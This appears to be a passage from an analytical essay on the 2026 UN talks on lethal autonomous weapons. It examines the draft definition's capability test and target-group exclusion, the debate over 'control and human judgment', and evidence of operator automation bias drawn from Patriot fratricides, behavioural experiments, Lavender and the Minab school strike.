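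The draft nearly lost its capability test by accident. On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair replaced some disputed words about components and dropped the word "can". His new text described components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target". Ireland noted that "to" could be read as a reference to design and intent. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain and Russia also asked for "can" back, Britain because the opening no longer fitted sub-paragraph (b) without it. The final wording, "is capable of", leaves less room to read the text as referring to design and intent.

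Before the group adopted the report, the chair also said in a formal session that only a system's abilities count, regardless of what its makers intended or what its main job is, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that the group had considered proposals for a purpose test but had not adopted them.

A drawback of the capability test is that it covers weapons whose autonomous mode nobody uses. If a navy buys a gun that can fire by itself and orders its crews to approve every shot, the gun still meets the description. A purpose test would let the navy argue that the gun is excluded because it doesn't plan to use that mode. But plans change faster than hardware, and an outsider can test what a gun can do more easily than what its owners intend. The capability test's breadth is also easier to accept because the description prohibits nothing, as Pakistan and France both reminded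 the meeting.

### People who choose a type of target

People always specify something about a weapon's targets. Harpy's engineers programmed it to look for radar emissions, and a government could argue that this human choice takes it out of the category of autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft ruled out that argument by stating that a system is not excluded just because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

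Some governments feared that this would cover missiles they had used for decades. The chair therefore split sub-paragraph (a) into two sentences in the version of 5 June 2026. Under the first, a system still meets the description even if a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under the second, a system is excluded when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Brazil said the second sentence was meant for fire-and-forget weapons. Norway added ship-defence guns to the list of systems that some delegations wanted to exclude, and called the June version "a marked step back".

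Türkiye insisted on preserving this exclusion in full, and Israel called it a necessary safeguard. China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might cover missiles with some human intervention. Deleting it would have left an exclusion for weapons whose users choose the target, with nothing to prevent that exclusion from being interpreted too broadly.

The word "group" caused the trouble, and Pakistan explained why most clearly in the United Nations transcript. Soldiers usually describe a group of targets by its characteristics, so "all tanks in this district" could count as a group that people have determined. The second sentence would then cancel the first. Pakistan's example was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for an extended period, the kind of weapon the talks were convened to address.

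In August the chair had suggested writing "specific group of targets". The ICRC asked him to change this to "group of specific targets", so that each target in the group would have to be specific. Austria, Switzerland, Bangladesh and others supported the change. The chair refused, saying that if people have determined every target in the group individually, the word "group" is unnecessary and the text could simply say "the specific target or targets". Pakistan and Mexico had already proposed that wording.

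The difference matters when a commander has identified a unit but not each vehicle in it. Suppose a scout reports a column of about ten tanks on a road. "Group of specific targets" suggests that the commander must have picked out each tank. "Specific group of targets" lets the commander pick the column and the missile select a tank within it. The second version excludes more weapons from the rules, but it better fits what a commander can know.

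The chair kept his word order, but his opponents got much of the meaning they wanted. He stated on 4 September that a specific group is one "that the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If the system determines which objects within a category or class to attack, the first sentence applies and the system still falls within the description. He then invited comments, and the United Nations transcript records no delegation contradicting him.

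This means that "enemy radars in this valley" describes a class of targets, not a specific group, even though it names a place. The description therefore still covers Harpy.

### A target chosen long ago

Brazil raised a further problem with the exclusion, which was that the situation around a target can change after launch. A missile that flies for a minute reaches a situation much like the one its crew saw, but a loitering munition may circle for hours or even days before it attacks the same target, and by then a school bus may have parked beside it. Ireland also said that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude a weapon only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

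The chair tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment an ordinary missile or torpedo will strike a moving ship. Under the chair's phrase, the exclusion would no longer have covered such weapons. Britain made a similar objection and proposed "circumstances of engagement", which the chair asked others to consider.

Norway would have preferred to leave the matter to the operative rules. A weapon with a long running time could then count as an autonomous weapon even if a person had chosen its target, and the rules on control would determine how long it could run. This is the cleaner solution, because information goes stale by degrees and a description can only include or exclude a weapon.

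On 3 September the chair presented a revised report but held the paragraph back for more work. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked delegations not to touch it. India said that afternoon that the group was close to a provisional understanding on the paragraph. The chair read out the understanding the next day. It deals with who determined the group of targets and sets no limit on how long ago they did so.

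### Room for later changes

Sub-paragraph (c) makes the description provisional. In December 2025 it already allowed for "any future understanding", modification and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". That last phrase favoured governments hoping to have their own weapons excluded later. By August 2026 the clause mentioned inclusion as well as exclusion, so negotiators could also add systems.

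Delegations wanted this clause for different reasons. Italy saw it as a way to postpone the argument about exempting particular weapons. Pakistan valued it because no agreement under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject. It also warned against making the text so narrow for the sake of precision that dangerous systems would be permanently excluded. Norway took some comfort from the clause but doubted that negotiators could broaden the definition as easily as they could narrow it. A government whose missiles are outside the rules is likely to object to a proposal to include them.

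### A missile and a ship's gun

Suppose a crew has a missile whose seeker switches on only near the target area. A scout reports five tanks beside a bridge, and the crew fires one missile at them.

1. The missile, its launcher and its seeker operate together, so they are a combination of the required kind.
2. The seeker can recognise tanks, settle on one of the five and guide the missile into it without further human action. The system identifies, selects and engages.
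3. The warhead can kill the tank's crew.
4. The crew determined the formation beside the bridge. On the chair's understanding this is a specific group of targets, so the missile falls outside the description.

The next day the crew fires an identical missile over a ridge because tanks often pass there. The first three answers stay the same, but this time the crew has chosen only a class of target, so the missile falls within the description.

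The description therefore defines a LAWS by what the weapon can do, but its exclusion depends on how an attack is carried out. This makes it hard to attach duties to development or purchase. A government buying the missile can't know whether it is buying a LAWS, since that depends on what future crews will see before they fire. It would be sensible to treat the missile as a LAWS if any planned use would make it one, but the exclusion contains no such rule. It is also unclear how the description applies if the five tanks drive off and the missile hits a sixth that has just arrived, because the group the crew determined did not include that tank.

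Phalanx, the ship-defence gun, falls within the description, which is a less comfortable result for the governments that own it. Its radar, computer and gun operate together. In automatic mode it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, and it keeps that capability when the crew switches it to another mode. The missiles it shoots at have nobody aboard, but the gun could also kill the pilot of an aircraft, and the capability to kill is what matters under the description. When the crew switches it on, they determine only a class of targets, anything that approaches in a certain way, rather than a specific missile or salvo.

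Czechia had asked the group to avoid this. According to the United Nations transcript, it did not want a reading that automatically covered air and missile defences working under tight time limits. A Czech lawyer could still argue that a supervising crew intervenes by watching and being able to stop the gun. The word "capable" counts against this argument, because the gun can complete the attack if the crew does nothing. A better route is to negotiate an exemption openly under sub-paragraph (c). Norway thought even an exemption unnecessary, since such guns raise no particular concern about human control and would meet sensible duties anyway.

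### How much the parties agreed on

In a post on EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the description only "a mixed success", and he asks in the subtitle whether it is consensus without agreement. His main evidence is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "integrated combination" and then "functionally integrated" components. Sari reads the older wording as covering a component only if the weapon needed it to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

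Components can operate together more loosely than that. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a program somewhere else may check it, and whichever gun is nearest may fire. A minute later, different machines may do the same jobs. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The capability test adds to the difficulty, since a sensor might count as a component merely because it *could* supply data for such an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

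The chair thought the group agreed on the substance and had been quarrelling about vocabulary. When he introduced the new phrase, he said it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. He asked governments whether they could live with the text, not whether they liked it. He kept calling it a working characterisation and warned against trying to solve every problem in one paragraph. Recording the group's understandings before adoption was a way to make the agreement last, because later negotiators can look up what the chair said the words meant.

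The chair has the better case on the capability test and on classes of targets. Governments proposed the alternatives openly, he explained why he rejected them, and nobody disputed his account when he read it out. That record would make it hard for a state to claim later that "designed to kill" was the agreed meaning.

Even so, a chair's statement is weaker than words in the text. At the same meeting, Türkiye's delegate said the description was merely descriptive and did not prejudge later understandings, and that the whole set of elements was a "technical reference" which created no legal obligations. Where the report uses "must", Türkiye read it only as a reminder of duties each state already had. Türkiye's reading doesn't contradict the chair on what a LAWS is, but it means a government can accept his description completely and still deny that anything follows from it.

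Sari's criticism is strongest on networks. Russia had wanted the description to cover systems whose sensors, command posts and weapons are in separate units. Israel had wanted to exclude external sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. Australia said it understood that the text was not aimed at decision-support systems that pass information to a LAWS. All three could accept "operating together", but they probably still disagreed. If a satellite finds a vehicle, a program on the ground picks it out and a drone attacks it, the satellite is part of the weapon on Russia's reading, while Israel could call it an outside source of information. The chair's statement of 4 September does not address which reading is right.

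## Stating what human control requires

The September 2026 description classifies Harpy as a lethal autonomous weapon but does not set out its crew's duties. Those come later in the same report, in a group of paragraphs that Canada and Panama both called the heart of the discussion. The central phrase in those paragraphs is the latest version of one that governments and campaigners have been rewording since 2013.

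### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

In April 2013 the British group Article 36 urged governments to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group later explained that it assumed most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding what is happening, isn't really in control either. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that second case. The phrase "individual attacks" mattered too, because without it a government could approve a whole campaign once and leave the rest to machines.

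The United States already had its own phrase in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper, the American delegation explained why it asked for judgement rather than control. It argued that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise no judgement, for instance by reflexively approving each recommended strike. It added that a weapon that guides itself may carry out a commander's intention more faithfully than a gunner could. The delegation defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon.

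Article 36 and the United States were both worried about the same unthinking operator. Article 36 would say he lacks real control, and the United States would say he has control but lacks judgement. The difference is more than vocabulary, because a commander can finish exercising judgement before the weapon is launched, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still do something afterwards. This matters to a state that builds loitering munitions with no link to their crews.

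Campaigners disliked "appropriate" because it sets no minimum. A ministry could decide that switching on a ship's gun involves an appropriate amount of human judgement, which may be right, and then decide the same for a drone over a city. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told delegates in 2016 that "meaningful" was better because it stated a general principle, while "appropriate" depended on the context.

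The compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the two sides' preferred nouns with an adjective close to the one the Americans wanted. Britain had promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft would have had states prohibit weapons that lacked such judgement and control. By December 2025, the rolling text of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts provided only that it "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. The earlier draft had made judgement and control a test that a weapon could fail, while the later text treated them as a means of complying with existing rules.

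The July 2026 draft no longer included "context-appropriate". It required "human judgement and control", the wording that the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked states to keep. In the final session, the chair kept the idea by giving context its own paragraph, which listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. Sri Lanka objected that armies could easily invoke context to lower the standard, the same complaint made earlier about "appropriate".

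The chair then reversed the two nouns, and the agreed phrase is "control and human judgment". Belgium had reminded the meeting that even the earlier order was a retreat from "meaningful human control", and Norway called it "a major concession". The phrase "meaningful human control" is still in use outside the text. The Red Cross put it in the title of a statement published during the November conference (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

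### Why the word order mattered

The word "human" naturally applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it may apply only to "judgment" in "control and human judgment", so a reader could conclude that the control need not be human. Delegations spent much of 1 September 2026 on this word order, and the United Nations transcript of that afternoon shows that most of them understood why it mattered.

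Israel supported the change because it thought people were likely to read the older phrase as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon. Britain supported the change for a different reason, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses, since some controls apply to people and others to equipment.

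A boundary programmed into a drone illustrates Britain's point, because it controls the drone even while nobody is watching. Pakistan replied that a person drew the boundary, that people take all such measures, and that leaving "human" out before "control" suggests "a machine could control itself". Both are right about a fixed boundary, but they would disagree about software that moves the boundary during the flight.

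China sided with Pakistan on the wording. It considers human control the core of the provision and judgement a part of it. Human Rights Watch also asked the chair to link "human" to both "control" and "judgement" in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Russia also accepts the word "control", provided that states choose its "specific forms and methods", as its delegate put it in the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting. In practice this has much the same effect as "appropriate levels", because a government can accept a demanding word if it alone decides what the word requires.

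The chair tried to settle the matter with a sentence that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Sri Lanka called "indirectly" a loophole that would reduce control to programming before the mission. Pakistan was more worried about "provided", because a commander could satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith that a launch would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

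Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible against threats that arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as meaning that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

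Norway's reading answers most of the objection. The law may require no new judgement after activation when a gun fires at a missile seconds away. But a loitering munition can wait for hours, and the duty to take constant care to spare civilians may well require its users to make a new judgement during that time. Finland is right about the point of no return, but that point comes shortly before impact for most weapons and at launch for those without a communications link.

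### Tracking and tracing

While diplomats argued over the word "meaningful", the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control. Their 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people have the control over an action that responsibility requires if the process that produces the action is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to whole systems of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

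The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. Suppose a crew launches Harpy to destroy a radar before an air raid, and headquarters then cancels the raid, which removes the reason for killing the radar's operators. If nobody can recall the aircraft, it will attack anyway, so the system fails to track its commanders' reasons, however carefully the crew thought before the launch.

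The *tracing* condition requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail when knowledge is split between several people. An engineer may know how often a sensor mistakes one kind of emitter for another, but not where the army will use it. If the officer who chooses the location knows which civilian emitters are there but not the error rate, neither person understands the possible effects well enough to answer for them.

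This account explains why a person pressing a button is weak evidence of human control. It also implies that more automation can increase control, which many campaigners would dislike. A missile that breaks off its attack when an ambulance drives up may track its commander's reasons better than one that a tired operator steers by hand.

The account is harder to use as a rule. Commanders have bad reasons as well as good ones, and someone has to decide which count as "relevant moral reasons". Engineers could test part of the tracking condition in a simulator by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the weapon's behaviour changes, but they couldn't test every fact that might matter. Tracing is more practical, because a rule can require an army to name the responsible person and record their training. The December 2025 draft similarly included a responsible chain of command and training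 for operators on what a weapon can and cannot do. Whether operators can use such training under pressure is a separate empirical question.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its crew's role

In June 2020 SIPRI and the Red Cross took a more practical approach in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson. They asked which measures an armed force can actually take to control a weapon that selects its own targets, and sorted them into three kinds:

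- limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and a mechanism that shuts it down
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with barriers and warnings
- arrangements between people and the machine that let someone supervise it, intervene and switch it off.

The scheme is useful because a military can combine the three kinds of measure. Phalanx on a warship far from other traffic needs less supervision during each burst, because the surroundings already reduce the danger to civilians. On a city street they don't, so the other measures have to be stricter and may still not be enough. Singapore's air-defence example is much less of a problem for this scheme than for a rule that someone must be able to intervene at every moment.

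The freedom to combine measures also lets a government cite short flight times to justify not building a recall link, or cite a recall link to justify long flights. Without a minimum for each measure, governments can use the scheme to justify almost any weapon that has at least some limits.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has kept the basic approach. In a paper urging governments to act early, it asks states to restrict the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use so that operators retain control and judgement. At the September session, its delegate gave the legal reasoning, saying that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Bulgaria took the same view. This seems the best answer to the complaint that "control" must mean steering the weapon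 directly, because a crew can limit the effects of a weapon it isn't steering.

### The measures in the draft

The December 2025 draft turned these ideas into five measures that "States should ensure". First, people would operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human would assess the legal obligations. Second, those responsible would be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Third, the system would not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even through learning in real time. Fourth, people would be able to deactivate it in time, or it would have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Fifth, states would confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

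The last measure, the restriction to military objects, was the first to be dropped and was missing from the July draft. The Red Cross argued that the group should restore it in a tighter form, limited to objectives that are military by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon might still target the bus after it has become a civilian object again, a mistake that is much less likely with a tank.

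The chair's suggestions for the final week also removed the reference to the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the Red Cross wanted the words back, although Norway accepted that "scale of the operation" already covered them. Norway argued that if a weapon must stop after a set number of attacks until someone authorises more, its results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended. The clause was also the last remaining part of the draft that resembled Article 36's "individual attacks", because it required a human decision partway through a series of attacks.

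The clause on changes to mission parameters drew more objections. Belgium feared that a weapon could propose a new mission to "someone working for the manufacturer", who would then approve it, so it asked that a human operating the system give the approval. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. China thought the clause might imply constant human control, and the United States called it a practical and legal problem. The chair's revision of 3 September replaced "substantially" with "material", which, according to the United Nations transcript, he considered more precise. Türkiye was still recording its own interpretation of the clause on the afternoon of 4 September, but the clause did not appear in the published text.

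*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compares the published report with the June draft. It found that the report dropped the limit on engagements, the clause on mission parameters and other safeguards, including some on whether people can foresee a weapon's effects. Its list of deletions doesn't include the limits on target types, duration and area, or the measure on deactivation. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and includes relevant measures. A shorter list of limits and measures therefore seems to have survived.

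Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The Red Cross considered them a minimum and pointed out that they contain no numbers for area or time. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and Australia would not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway called the chair's introductory sentence clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may have been good diplomacy, but a commander can't tell from the sentence whether he needs a recall link.

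The United States objected to one passage in the list as too weak, because the passage required only that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, while the law requires them to actually limit them as necessary. It considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It would have required deactivation and intervention during a mission only "to the extent feasible". This position is coherent, but it makes the measures that operate after launch the easiest to drop.

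### One mission under both texts

The following mission and its figures are invented. A commander wants to clear a valley of mobile air-defence radars before transport planes cross it at three in the morning. The weapon is a reusable drone that carries four missiles and finds radars by their emissions. The table lists the commander's orders beside the December measures and shows what seems to have happened to each measure in September.

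| December 2025 measure | Invented order | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command and human legal assessment | One named officer assesses the expected harm and approves the launch | Apparently kept |
| Types of target | Two models of military radar | Apparently kept |
| Duration | 40 minutes | Apparently kept |
| Area | 12 by 8 kilometres | Apparently kept |
| Number of engagements | Two, then the drone must ask for new approval | Dropped |
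| No change of mission parameters without a human | The drone may choose its route but not extend the area or add targets | Dropped |
| Deactivation | Radio recall; the drone flies home if it loses the link for three minutes | Apparently kept |
| Military objects only | No attack on any other kind of object | Dropped before September |

After 20 minutes, the drone has destroyed two radars and detects a third, 600 metres outside the area. Under the December measures, it should not attack this radar, because it has used up its approved engagements and may not attack outside the area or change the boundary itself.

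Suppose that its manufacturer has programmed it to extend the area by up to a kilometre when it has a radar in view. The December draft had a clause specifically on this. Under the September report, a lawyer who objected would have to rely on the general requirement of control and human judgment. The army could reply that its engineers had exercised control indirectly, months earlier, when they chose the one-kilometre margin, and the wording of the requirement does not clearly rule out that reading.

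If headquarters cancels the flight after 25 minutes, the officer can use the recall link to bring the drone home, so the system tracks the commander's reasons in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. Without the link, the drone would go on killing radar crews for up to a quarter of an hour to protect planes that were no longer coming.

A second army might send a similar drone over 3,000 square kilometres for nine hours, with forty models of radar on its list and no recall link, only a mechanism that destroys the drone at the end. Like the first army, it could claim to have taken the measures, because it limited the targets, the area and the duration, and the December draft accepted self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation. But multiplying area by time gives a rough idea of the opportunity for something unforeseen to happen, and the result is about 420 times larger than in the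 first mission.

### Does a vague phrase help or hurt?

Ukraine's delegate said on 1 September that control and judgement were "not entirely defined". He said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it knowing that some could exploit the gap.

The strategy of using a loose phrase is defensible. Humanitarian law also uses many vague terms. It requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm without setting a numerical threshold for either, and courts and military lawyers decide what these terms mean case by case. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, asked what a reasonable commander would have concluded, a standard that Ukraine mentioned in the same speech. A detailed rule written in 2014 would probably have been designed around the drones of that time. A loose phrase has also let governments reach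 some agreement, since even Russia now affirms that human control matters.

The comparison with "excessive" is weaker than it looks, though, because a norm can hardly develop from practice that outsiders can't see. Humanitarian lawyers can argue about an actual strike, with a known target and a count of the dead, and sometimes a court rules on it. But armies keep most of their legal reviews and operating limits for autonomous weapons to themselves, so outsiders rarely learn how large an area a commander thought acceptable.

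Several governments have also denied that the phrase is a standard. Australia said control and human judgment are a means of complying with humanitarian law, not a distinct obligation. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that these words "do not establish new legal standards". If critics accuse either government of falling short of the phrase, it will answer that the phrase set no standard to meet.

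Vague wording was probably worth its drawbacks in the early years, when governments had not yet accepted that people must remain involved. By 2026 they had broadly accepted this, and the open questions were how long a weapon could operate, over what area, and how people could stop it. Delegations had spent three years writing a list of measures that began to answer these questions, then removed several of the more specific ones in the last weeks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still calls the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and it may be. Negotiators could improve the text without agreeing on one maximum area for every weapon. They could start by requiring each army to write down its own limits before a launch and keep the record, so that someone could later compare the two drones.

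## Checking whether the operator has control in practice

An inspector can learn from an army's written limits what the commander ordered, but not whether the operator could have noticed a bad target and stopped the attack. That depends on how long the operator had, what the screen displayed and whether the operator had been taught to question it. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking *automation bias*. Some of the best combat evidence of it comes from the Patriot air-defence system.

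### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, as Harpy does. The crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile killed both men on board.

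Formally, humans were in control throughout. The crew watched the screen, made the required check and launched the missile themselves. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

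But the crew had little to go on besides the symbol. Patriot's engineers had programmed it to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, using criteria so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power, and its crew didn't know. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it means a battery cut off from its headquarters, not a machine acting alone.)

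The inquiry also criticised the training, which taught crews to respond fast, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". Had this crew held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes. That is compatible with a one-minute decision, because the three minutes include the time until the missile hit. More time would have helped only if the crew had been willing to use it to question the symbol.

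*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the second loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F-18. The pilot, Nathan White, died on 2 April, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane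 Shootdown* (2004).

This case is more troubling than the first for anyone drafting a control requirement, because commanders had responded to an accident by adding a human safeguard, and the person operating it launched a missile by mistake. An army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

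American air-defence systems already had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined this requirement and that officials considered it met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He also doubts that diligence can solve the problem. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at staying alert under those conditions. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar incidents were still occurring in tests in 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

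### What experiments add

Two accidents can't show how often people trust a machine too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge trusted it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not hold for soldiers. If it does, a short course on AI could make an operator more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

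Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy and then heard a robot's opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds well over half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

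Wrong recommendations can also mislead trained professionals who have more time. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional help from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, but its design is useful because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong and could measure the effect of the errors.

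Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent after. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too, but Hawley had warned of the same effect in pilots and Patriot crews.

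### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The system gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100, and its list at one point held up to 37,000 people, according to Fortune's summary (2024). The magazine's sources were unnamed intelligence officers. One of them called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

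The September 2026 description of autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, since officers approved each strike. +972 itself wrote in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. But the sources' account, if true, describes a review that could hardly have worked. They said intelligence officers knew the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, some 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man confused with a militant of the same name. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in just over 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

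The Israeli military denied this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Conversation reported that the military also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

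The two accounts could both be accurate, because the military described what its procedures require and the officers gave their account of what they did. Outsiders can't tell without records of how long each review took and what the analyst opened. The unnamed officers may have exaggerated or described an unusual unit, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Still, several of them gave similar accounts, and the military's reply included no figures for review times.

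### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised the same doubts on a larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes munitions and lines of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

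On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, by June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, but it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

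Most of what is known about the decision comes from leaks. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), an article in a partisan newsletter that also drew on Bloomberg, reports that some of these staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, which it did not do in this case. CNN's sources, however, said that the platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school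 strike, report reveals*.

Both could be true if Maven warned that records were old but did not detect anything wrong with this one. But they would need different remedies. Better alerts would help staff who relied on the software to find mistakes, but not staff who were already ignoring alerts because they had no time.

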